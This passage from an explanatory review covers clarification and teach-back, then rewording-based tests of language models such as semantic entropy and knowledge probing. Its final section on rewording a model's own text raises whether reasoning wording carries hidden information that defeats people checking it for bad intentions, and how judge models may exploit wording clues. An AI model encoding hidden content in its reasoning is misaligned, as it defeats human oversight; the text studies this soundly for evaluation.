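so asking is worthwhile when p × d × C > A. This also gives a way to choose between explicit and implicit checks. Suppose an explicit check takes 10 seconds and reveals 95% of errors, while an implicit one takes 2 seconds and reveals 70%. With C at 300 seconds and ignoring the time a correction takes, the expected costs are:

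| Probability of misunderstanding | No check | Implicit check | Explicit check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **1.5 s** | 2.5 s | 10.1 s |
| 5% | 15 s | **6.5 s** | 10.8 s |
| 20% | 60 s | 20 s | **13 s** |

Skipping the check is best below about 1%, an implicit check is best from there to about 11%, and an explicit check is best above that. Designers of spoken systems used a similar scale, but they also had the system reject what it had heard if confidence was very low. Skantze notes that these designers often set the thresholds by hand and kept them the same throughout a conversation. A system with fixed thresholds would check a trivial detail as readily as an important one.

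The rule is only as good as the estimate of p. Speech recognisers produced a confidence score, but a high score did not always mean the result was correct. For a language model, p may be high if the model's interpretation changes when the tester rewords the request.

### Teach-back in medicine

The best evidence that restating helps comes from medicine. In *teach-back*, a nurse or doctor explains something and asks the patient to say it back in their own words. If the patient gets something wrong, the professional explains it again and repeats the check. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study showing why this may be necessary. In the study, 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of patients could state it correctly.

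Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of teach-back and found that 19 reported a benefit, but they rated only four of the studies as strong and rated seven as weak. The studies also measured very different things, from knowledge of medicines to happiness. In one small study of inhaler use, 86% of patients had the right technique after one round of teach-back, and all did after a second. In another study, patients with diabetes remembered more right after teach-back than after education alone, but the advantage had disappeared two weeks later.

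In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) tested the method in a Dutch emergency department. They compared 239 patients who went home after the usual conversation with 244 whose nurse added teach-back. Researchers asked both groups about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back, and asked again by telephone two to four days later.

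| Patients with incomplete understanding | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Of at least one topic, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| Of at least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| Of reasons to come back, at discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| Of reasons to come back, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds. The figures at discharge probably overstate the method's benefit, because the teach-back patients had just practised answering on the same four topics and heard corrections. The later figures are a better guide, and the gap on at least one topic was then 19 percentage points, down from 37 at discharge. Mahajan and colleagues also did not assign patients at random. The usual-discharge group came first, and more of its conversations took place at busy times.

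Results from randomised trials are more mixed. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine trials with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was in giving children the right dose of medicine. In one trial, 5.4% of caregivers in the teach-back group made an error with a daily medicine, compared with 47.8% in the other group. But the teach-back group also received picture-based instructions and a demonstration, so the trial can't show how much the restating contributed.

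Two of the trials come closer to isolating the effect of teach-back. In one, adding teach-back to visual instructions on how much toothpaste to give a child produced no significant further improvement. In the other, teach-back and multimedia lessons on diabetes worked about equally well, and both worked better than routine education. Şenol and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis, mainly of adults, in which teach-back had no consistent effect on knowledge, although people became more confident and followed health advice better. Teach-back seems most useful for precise instructions that a person will soon have to carry out. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts or how much of it comes from saying the information back.

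### Paraphrase probes in surveys

A poor restatement may be the fault of the original message. Survey designers use this to test questionnaires. An interviewer reads a question aloud and asks the respondent to repeat it in their own words, a technique known as a *paraphrase probe*.

Suppose a library plans to ask, "How often did you use the library last month?" and several people restate this as "How many times did I go to the building?" They would leave out any electronic books they borrowed from home. If the library wants to count those, it should change the question, because future respondents won't have an interviewer to correct them.

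Probes like this usually involve few people, so they are better at finding possible misunderstandings than at estimating how common each one is. Some respondents repeat the question almost word for word, which reveals little about how they understood it. An interviewer can then ask what they would include in their answer.

### How language models clarify and confirm

Early chatbots based on language models usually answered without checking that they had understood. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared two collections of conversations between people and such chatbots with a third in which a person played the assistant. The chatbots clarified something in 2% of their turns, and their users in 6%. But the human assistants also did so in only about 2% of turns, so the low rate may partly reflect the assistant's role.

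Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistant did when it was a chatbot, but only 1.7 times as many when it was a person.

A system can give extra information instead of asking. A single reply could tell the library member both how to renew the book and how to return it early. This works if the member only has to read a little more, but not if the system has to act, because it can't both renew the book and accept its return.

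Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 real requests in which a model should clarify, ask a follow-up question or simply answer. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They correctly handled almost all the requests that needed no question, but only about 2% of the others. With a second program indicating when to ask, a small model's score rose to 54%.

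The "right" behaviour in RIFTS is based on a prediction. The researchers trained a program to forecast, from a request alone, whether the user would later have to clear up a misunderstanding. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They kept only requests for which its forecast was correct and confident, which helps, but some of those requests may not have needed a question. The same kind of forecaster was used to decide when the small model should ask, so part of the improvement may come from similarities between the two forecasters' predictions.

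Models may also ask at different moments from people. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in the game Minecraft. The builders almost never asked about ambiguous phrases such as "the previous one". They guessed, placed a block and often asked "like that?" afterwards. Language models given the same conversations sometimes asked which meaning was right before they acted, but did not use checks such as "like that?". Models that reasoned first asked more questions, and more relevant ones, although only one person judged relevance.

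The builders' approach makes sense under the cost rule because moving a misplaced block takes seconds and the other person can see the mistake at once. A system that sends emails or spends money should ask first, because it may not be able to undo a mistake.

### Whether questions make users less careful

Assistants now ask more questions before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users. The 180 participants each received an assistant's recommendations for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement in the instructions. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

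The questions made a recommendation fit the participant's preferences better, but they could not reduce the number of planted errors because the researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
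| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (average out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Participants who answered questions relied on the assistant more, even though its recommendations contained just as many errors. Their general trust ratings were not significantly higher, although 81% agreed that the questions made them trust the final answer more. The gap between acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations hardly changed, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them. People seem to have become more willing to accept any recommendation without becoming worse at telling good ones from bad.

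The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations whose error concerned one of those topics and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited this preference but would arrive after the deadline. A participant might have felt that the assistant had already dealt with installation. But the parts of the recommendation that the assistant had asked about also matched the participant's stated preference, so Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of the question from the appeal of a tailored answer.

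This adds a hidden cost to asking. If 10% of a system's answers contain an error that costs the user 300 seconds, a rise of 13 percentage points in the acceptance of faulty answers adds an expected

0.13 × 0.10 × 300 ≈ 4 seconds

to every question-and-answer session. That may still be worth paying, since the questions also made participants more satisfied and led to fewer requests for changes based on personal preference.

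### Copied words and polite agreement

A system can produce a convincing restatement by repeating the speaker's words. This was useful on the telephone, because the system might have misheard "Reuver" as "Winsum". Typed words arrive intact, so repeating them shows almost nothing about whether the system understood them. Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots acknowledged requests too often, for example by repeating part of the instruction, and thought this gave a false sense of understanding.

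A better restatement uses different words and says what the system will do. The member can object to several details in "I'll extend your loan to 14 May, so you won't need to bring the book back on Friday", but to nothing in "You have a book due on Friday but you'll be away".

Speakers may also accept a wrong restatement. Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 exchanges from their main analysis, including some in which callers had accepted a wrong result, either by accident or on purpose. Their figures on how callers signal a problem therefore omit these cases, in which the check fails most completely. People may also leave an error uncorrected after noticing it. Zheng and colleagues' participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the planted error.

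When a system asks "Is that right?", the easiest reply is yes. It can instead offer alternatives, such as "Do you want to renew the book or return it early?", so that the user has to choose. Teach-back avoids the same problem by asking patients to explain what they were told rather than asking "Do you understand?", which they can answer with a yes.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

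Even an accurate restatement in fresh words may be weak evidence that a language model understands a text. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

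They explain why this matters by treating each way of understanding a concept as a function. Let f(x) be 1 if someone counts x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct function. A set of questions S is a *keystone* for people if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*,

whenever f is a way in which a person might understand the concept. In other words, anyone who gets those questions right has understood it. A definition can serve as a keystone because people's mistakes follow patterns. A person who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly.

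A model's mistakes may not follow the same patterns. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether an example was valid, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report this last figure as 0.55 because they double the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

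Some of these failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks, since many people can define a sonnet but not write a good one. Current models are also much more capable. The warning still applies to any check that stops at an explanation. The library's model might correctly restate the rule that a reservation blocks a renewal, then renew a reserved book. A tester should follow the restatement with cases where the model must apply the rule.

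### Testing a model's own judgements of paraphrase

The same gap can affect a model that judges whether two texts mean the same. Its "yes" or "no" might be inconsistent with its other judgements about the same texts. *Oracle-Checker Scheme for Evaluating a Generative Large Language Model* (Zeng, Wang and Ibbetson, 2024) proposes a way to test this. The *oracle* is the model that answers, and the *checker* is a simpler program that asks the oracle further questions before accepting its answer.

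They took the idea from a classic problem about networks of numbered points. Two networks have the same structure if renumbering the points of one produces the other. If an oracle says that the structures are the same, the checker can ask for the renumbering and try it out. If the oracle says that they differ, no single example can prove it, so the checker does the following:

1. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random.
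2. It renumbers the points at random and shows the oracle the result.
3. It asks which network the result came from.

A capable oracle can always tell the structures apart if they differ. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of getting all n questions right is (½)ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten questions.

For sentences, a phrase-by-phrase match replaces the renumbering. If the model answers "yes", meaning that two sentences are equivalent, the checker pairs up similar phrases and prompts the model to judge whether each pair is equivalent. It accepts the "yes" if equivalent pairs cover nearly all of a sentence. If the model answers "no", the checker prompts it to paraphrase both sentences, picks one paraphrase at random, and prompts the model to identify which sentence it came from.

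The two sentences in the earlier pair differ in whether the member or someone else has reserved the book. A model that classifies them as different in meaning should be able to match "I'm waiting for a book that someone else has out" to the sentence in which the member made the reservation. If it can't, the checker has reason to doubt its classification.

The test for "no" is weaker for sentences than for networks. Random renumbering removes every trace of the original numbers, but a paraphrase often keeps some of the original words. A model could use those words to identify the source even if the two sentences meant the same. Zeng and colleagues reduce this risk by using only paraphrases that the checker can also match with the other sentence. In the test for "yes", the checker may reject a correct answer because a good paraphrase can reorganise a sentence so thoroughly that its phrases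 no longer match.

Both tests rely mostly on the model's own output, so the checker will miss a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as treating "overdue" as "reserved". To catch such an error, the tester needs some pairs that people have already judged.

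## Rewording a question to find out what a model knows

A tester normally records a failure when a model answers two wordings of a question differently, but the disagreement can also be useful. If the model gets one wording right and the other wrong, a tester who had tried only the wording it got wrong would have concluded that it lacked the fact. And if its answers to many wordings disagree, a user who doesn't know the right answer has a reason to look it up.

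### Why one wording gives only a lower bound

An early test of how many facts BERT had learned asked it to fill in blanks in sentences, using one hand-written sentence for each of 41 kinds of fact. BERT's first choice for "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel, but for "DirectX is created by ___" it was Microsoft, which is correct.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may have learned a fact from sentences worded quite differently from the tester's. A wrong answer to one wording therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. They treated the score from a single wording as a lower bound on the model's knowledge and tried to raise it by finding better wordings.

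"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" used two methods to find new sentences. One searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both halves of a known fact, such as a product and its maker, and kept the words that linked them. The other translated an existing sentence into German and back. The paper then used a separate set of facts to choose among the candidates. With the hand-written sentences, the smaller version of BERT had scored 31.1%, compared with 22.0% for always giving the most common answer.

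| Sentences used | Best single sentence | Average of the best five | Weighted average | Right with any sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written and paraphrased | 34.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% | 47.9% |
| Hand-written and from Wikipedia | 31.6% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 52.6% |

Small changes in wording sometimes raised accuracy a great deal. For the position a sports player occupies, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised it by 23.2 percentage points. The largest gain the researchers list, 60 points, came from replacing "is affiliated with the ... religion" with "who converted to ...". The second phrase is hardly a rewording of the first, since most people never converted to their religion, but the correct answer stays the same.

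BERT dates from 2018, so these figures don't measure how much current models know. The argument about lower bounds still applies, but it depends on right answers reflecting knowledge, and some are lucky. In the BERT test, the correct answer was "French" for more than half of the people whose native language the model had to name. A model that had learned only to write "French" in that blank would have seemed to know most of these people's native languages.

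### Why counting the best of several wordings overstates

The last column of the table counts a fact as known if any of the sentences drew out the right answer. This gives luck many more chances. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses independently among four options each time. The chance that it is right at least once in five wordings is

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76%.

With 20 wordings it would be 99.7%.

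Suppose that a model knows half of the answers, gives those correctly however the questions are worded, and guesses the rest. It will be right on about 62.5% of questions in any one wording, and on 88% in at least one of five. Requiring the right answer in all five wordings would give almost exactly 50%, the share it knows. But that rule undercounts what a model knows if it can produce some facts only in some wordings, which was the problem Jiang and colleagues set out to solve.

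BERT's guesses were more likely to be right than words picked at random from its vocabulary. After "DirectX is developed by", its five most probable answers were Intel, Microsoft, IBM, Google and Nokia. If BERT's top answer varies among technology companies across dozens of differently worded sentences, at least one of those answers will probably be Microsoft. The 52.6% is therefore best read as the most that any way of choosing among those sentences could achieve.

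A tester can estimate the effect of luck by adding questions about invented people or products, with one option marked as correct at random. The model can't have learned these answers, so its score on them shows how often it answers at least one wording correctly by luck.

### Picking, voting and averaging

There are fairer ways to use several wordings. The simplest is to pick the wording that works best and use it for every question of that kind. The tester must pick the wording using one set of questions and report the score on another, or luck will again inflate the score.

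Voting means asking the question in every wording and taking the most common answer. It needs nothing but the answers, so it works with any chatbot. Averaging also takes account of how probable each answer was. Jiang and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, so the score for an answer y over K wordings was

score(y) = (1/K) Σ log P(y | wording i).

Their DirectX example shows how the choice of method can change the result. The probabilities below come from the logarithms they reported:

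| Sentence | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | 11% | 35% |
| ___ released the DirectX | 17% | Under 5% |
| DirectX is created by ___ | 11% | 10% |

Microsoft wins the vote two to one. If the tester averages the probabilities, Intel wins by about 15% to 13% because of its high score in the first row. If the tester averages their logarithms instead, Microsoft wins again, because a very low probability in any one wording greatly lowers an answer's average.

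Across the study, averaging usually beat the best single sentence, and learned weights did better still. Adding more sentences did not always help, and one sentence tended to get most of the weight, with the others supplementing it. These results depended on using known answers to reject bad sentences, which a user rewording a question to an ordinary chatbot cannot do.

### Semantic entropy

Often nobody knows the right answer to a question, but we still need to judge how far to trust the model's answer. *Semantic entropy* estimates this from how widely the model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find what they call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when repeatedly asked what the drug sotorasib targets, one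 model sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes a different form.

The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its replies. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each further answer with one answer from each existing group. If the two entail each other, given the question, add the new answer to that group. If it matches none, start a new group.
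4. Find the share of answers in each group, p, and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose a member asks the library's model how many times a loan can be renewed. Out of ten replies, seven mean once, two mean twice and one means never. "Once" and "You can renew it one time" belong in the same group. The entropy is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Entropy is measured here in *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. An entropy of 0.80 may be easier to interpret as e⁰·⁸⁰ ≈ 2.2, which means the replies are as varied as if they were spread evenly over 2.2 answers.

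This version counts the answers in each group. When the model's probabilities are available, the researchers add up the answers' probabilities instead, but they found that counting worked about as well.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average *AUROC* of 0.790. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy calculated from the exact wording of the answers rather than their meaning scored 0.691.

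The entailment check can also be too strict here. One model was asked when a television service launched. It sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as unsure, although the answers agreed for most purposes.

### Rewording the question as well

Asking a model a question repeatedly in the same words shows only how much its answers vary for that wording. A model might give the same wrong answer ten times because of one word in the question, and give a different answer when that word is changed. Farquhar and colleagues suggested extending their method by rewording the question, which they compared to cross-examination.

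Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, had already tried a simple version. They had a model reword each multiple-choice question ten times and answer each version with its most probable reply. They took the most common answer as the final one and its share of the ten as the confidence. They compared four instructions for rewording: replace words with synonyms, change the structure, rebuild the question completely, or expand it with more detail. Synonyms and expansion generally worked best.

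The table compares expanding the question with repeatedly sampling answers to the original, for a set of school science questions. The *Brier score* penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, so lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy: repeated | Accuracy: expanded | AUROC: repeated | AUROC: expanded | Brier: repeated | Brier: expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 60.2% | 0.600 | 0.847 | 0.511 | 0.509 |
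| Llama 2 7B | 43.6% | 37.3% | 0.602 | 0.687 | 0.761 | 0.778 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.2% | 44.1% | 0.753 | 0.784 | 0.679 | 0.715 |

Expansion made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also produced more wrong answers. It probably caused some of the errors it helped to detect, since a question the model could answer in its original wording may become confusing when expanded. Expansion barely changed the Brier score, which reflects both effects, for Mistral and worsened it for the two Llama models. This seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that a well-chosen rewording method generally matches or beats the alternatives.

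Some expansions also added information to the question. One question asked which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the expanded version added that this happened "through enzyme secretion". The model wrote its rewordings without access to the answer options, so it could easily add a detail that favoured one of them. Yang and colleagues suspected that some of their rewordings had completely destroyed the original meaning.

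A better design takes the answer from the original question and uses the rewordings only to judge how far to trust it. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*. They wrote three rewordings of each question, rejecting any that were too far from the original or too close to it, and sampled eight answers to each rewording. They then grouped all 24 answers by meaning and calculated a single entropy.

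They also improved the grouping, by combining exact matches, similarity scores and entailment and then reconsidering borderline cases. The table separates the two changes, using general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and questions based on Wikipedia (SQuAD) that the models had to answer without seeing the article:

| AUROC | SQuAD: Llama 3 8B | SQuAD: Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA: Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA: Qwen3 14B |
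|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| With rewording only | 0.751 | 0.633 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| With better grouping only | 0.800 | 0.701 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| With both | 0.806 | 0.754 | 0.871 | 0.887 |

Rewording alone raised scores slightly on TriviaQA and lowered them on SQuAD. With better grouping, adding rewordings raised Qwen3's scores by about 0.05 but barely changed Llama's. When the models could read the article, adding rewordings to the better grouping did not help. Each set had only 500 questions, so differences of 0.01 mean little. The best score, 0.887, came partly from rewording, but a tester with limited time should probably improve the grouping first.

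Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, compared the two sources of variation. They calculated one entropy from one answer to each of five rewordings and another from five answers to the original question. On TriviaQA, the entropy from rewordings predicted errors better for Gemma 3 27B (AUROC 0.761 against 0.636) but slightly worse for Llama 3 8B (0.705 against 0.731).

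Neither measure worked on arithmetic word problems, where Gemma's scores were 0.334 and 0.383. A score below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to vary less than right ones. But the study marked an answer correct if enough of its text overlapped with the reference answer, which is a poor way to mark arithmetic, so this result needs repeating with proper marking.

### Splitting the spread

If a tester collects several answers to each of several wordings, they can work out how much of the entropy comes from each source. The total is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. The spread *within* wordings is the average of the entropies calculated separately for each wording. The rest is the spread *between* wordings:

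H(between) = H(pooled) − average of H(wording i).

With the same number of answers to each wording, the result can't be negative. In the examples below, the library's model gives ten answers to each of two wordings, and each answer means either once or twice:

| Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 once, 5 twice | 5 once, 5 twice | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 once | 10 twice | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
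| 9 once, 1 twice | 1 once, 9 twice | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The total is the same in every row, but the remedies differ. In the first row, the model is split between two answers however the member words the question, so it probably needs to consult the rules. In the second, its answer changes only when the wording does. Someone should read the two wordings to check whether they mean the same thing. If they do, the model is reacting to an irrelevant difference. If they don't, the original question may have been ambiguous, and the model could ask the member what they meant.

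Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measure sensitivity to wording by the between share of the total, which would be 0.37/0.69, or about 53%, in the third row. They calculate it from the variance of the answers' embeddings instead of sorting answers into groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as close rather than only as the same or different. They found that spreading samples across paraphrases gave better estimates of uncertainty and, unlike the loose expansions in *Just rephrase it!*, did not lower accuracy.

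Separating the effect of wording from sampling noise requires several answers per wording. With only one, all the noise appears to come from the wording, and even two are too few. If a model is equally likely to answer "once" or "twice", two answers will agree half the time, so the estimated entropy within wordings will average about 0.35 when the true value is 0.69.

Researchers use the names for the two parts in opposite ways. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the situation itself, as with a coin toss. Cox and colleagues call the spread between wordings epistemic. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) instead uses "epistemic" for the spread within each wording, and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats disagreement between interpretations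 as aleatoric.

The reversal occurs because the two approaches reword the question differently. One uses paraphrases, which should all have the same answer, so disagreement between the answers indicates an error by the model. The other uses clarifications, each of which resolves an ambiguity in its own way. For example, "How long can I keep the book?" might become "How long is the first loan?" or "How long can I keep it with a renewal?" These have different correct answers, so disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the original question. A tester who mixes paraphrases with clarifications can't interpret the result.

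### Where these methods stand in 2026

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 ways of detecting false answers on 17 datasets, with the same answers and marking for every method. Semantic entropy did much worse than in the original study. The table shows its average AUROC on question answering alongside three alternatives:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
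|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using entailment | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

*Perplexity* measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. It needs only one answer, so it takes far less computation than methods that need several. SAPLMA is a classifier that examines the model's internal activity, and it needs access to the model and a set of answers that someone has already marked.

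SelfCheckGPT is the most instructive comparison because it used the same repeated answers as semantic entropy. It checks whether the other answers support or contradict the one the user will see, while semantic entropy ignores which answer that is. If nine replies agree and the user gets a tenth that differs, the entropy is low even though the user's reply is probably wrong. This may explain part of the gap.

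The comparison put semantic entropy at some disadvantage because it used five answers per question instead of ten. It also included multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension, which Farquhar and colleagues had not designed their test for. Other recent tests on TriviaQA still give semantic entropy scores of around 0.73 to 0.83, but a score from one study doesn't carry over to other models and tasks. *OpenHalDet* did not test semantic reformulation entropy or the method from *Just rephrase it!*, so it doesn't show whether rewording would have closed the gap. All the models in the table are much smaller than the leading ones.

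### When a model is consistently wrong

All these methods treat agreement between answers as a sign of knowledge, so they fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. When asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, for example, Gemma 3 always answered "The Gangster", while the reference answer was "The Kentuckian". The entropy of such answers is zero, as it would be if the model were right every time.

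Models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time they are asked a question. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, put questions from SQuAD to Llama 3 8B, ten times each. For about 12% of the questions it got wrong, all ten outputs were identical. The share with zero semantic entropy, where all ten outputs have the same meaning, must be at least as high, because answers can agree in meaning without using the same words. Taparia and colleagues found that when answers varied little across both rewordings and repeated runs, 17% were still wrong, compared with 83% when both kinds of variation were high.

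Rewording can expose some of these errors. The question about Matthau is slightly ambiguous, since his first film could be the first he appeared in or the first he was credited in. Specifying which one is meant might change the answer. But if the model learned a common misconception from its training text, it will probably repeat it in every wording, and more samples and paraphrases would then make the error look more trustworthy.

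Li, Dai and Li tried to make such errors easier to detect by training the model to express the same answer in many different ways. They hoped that a model that knew a fact well would vary only its wording, while one that was guessing would vary its meaning too. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.778 to as much as 0.816 for Llama 3, and from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen2.5. But ordinary training on the same task raised Qwen2.5 to 0.803, so the varied answers account for only part of its gain.

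This can help only if the model has some uncertainty for the training to bring out. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not address systematic errors and that these need separate treatment. For factual errors, that usually means checking a source outside the model, such as the library's rules.

### How much varied requests draw out

A user who wants to learn about a subject, not just check one fact, might ask a model about it in many ways. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the resulting answers are. The 2026 version of their study covers 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, and 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. Each model received 200 requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about" followed by the topic. It answered each request once from memory and once with extracts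 from web pages, which produced 1.7 million responses across all the models.

A program split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that entail each other. For each model and topic, the researchers calculated e^H, where H is the entropy of the groups, the same measure that gave 2.2 in the renewal example. A score of 1,000 means the claims are as varied as 1,000 distinct, equally common claims. A high score is good here because an essay question can be answered with many different correct claims, whereas a question about renewals has only one correct answer.

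Each model made roughly 8,000 claims per topic in each condition, on average, but the average diversity of models answering from memory was only about 940. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers discarded some claims to compare the models fairly, but they suggest a lot of repetition. Giving the models web extracts raised the average diversity by about 660. Even the best model, GPT-5, averaged only 2,621 over 200 requests, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results for each topic.

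The requests were not strict paraphrases. An essay and a short explanation are different tasks, so the responses should be expected to differ, which makes the repetition more striking. True paraphrases would probably produce even less variety. But the study can't show how much of the variety came from differences between the requests, because each model answered each request only once per condition and the study didn't include 200 repetitions of the same request for comparison. Sampling noise alone would have produced some variety.

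A low score also does not show that a model lacks the missing information. A model may have learned an unusual fact about the Berlin Wall but never include it in an essay, because more familiar facts are more probable. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, although they have usually learned more. The researchers suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Smaller models could also have scored higher because they generated more false claims. The study did not check whether claims were true, so false ones added as much to the score as true ones. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in the Qwen family.

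Asking about something specific is therefore likely to draw out more than asking for another essay. Changing the language might help too. All the requests were in English, and the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local one for five of the eight countries the researchers checked, and significantly less for none. Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 knew more about a country's writers when asked in that country's language, which suggests that a user who asks in Korean or French may get some of the missing claims.

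## Rewriting a model's own text to see whether its wording carries information

A tester can also reword what a model has written and check whether a model that uses the text performs as well as before. This may be the same model, continuing from its own notes, or another model that takes the text as input or training data. If it performs equally well with the reworded text, the ordinary meaning of the original was enough for that performance.

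A fall in performance is harder to interpret. The original wording may have carried something beyond its ordinary meaning, the rewording may have lost content, or the unfamiliar style may have made the text harder for the model reading it to use. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check for mistakes or bad intentions, because the check is only useful if the text means roughly the same to the model as to people.

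### Controls

The paraphrasing model should not see the question, or it might correct a mistake in the reasoning and so improve the answer. People should compare a sample of the rewordings with the originals. The tester should also measure how much performance falls when the text is removed, since rewording can't lower performance much if the model never needed the text.

Another control is to reword a different passage. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) used this control to study judge models, which read the log of an agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. In one collection of 311 logs, planted errors left such clear traces in the wording that a simple classifier could find the faulty step in every log by scoring each step separately. A judge might rely on the same traces instead of checking the steps against each other.

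Xu and Gao therefore had one model paraphrase the reasoning at the faulty step and, separately, as a control, at the step before it. A judge that relied on the wording should lose accuracy only when the faulty step is paraphrased. With that step paraphrased, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both within the range of chance. The control lowered each model's accuracy by less than 2 points. People considered 56 of 60 paraphrases equivalent to the originals and found slight differences in the other four.

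But the simple classifier, without retraining, still found the faulty step in 273 of the 285 logs used for this test. The paraphrases had weakened the clue without removing it, so the judges' steady scores are only moderate evidence that they ignored it. If a rewording removes a share b of the wording's effect and performance falls by d points, the full effect is roughly d/b. For example, if the rewording removes only a fifth of the effect, a fall of 1 point implies a full effect of roughly 5 points.

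### Paraphrasing a model's reasoning

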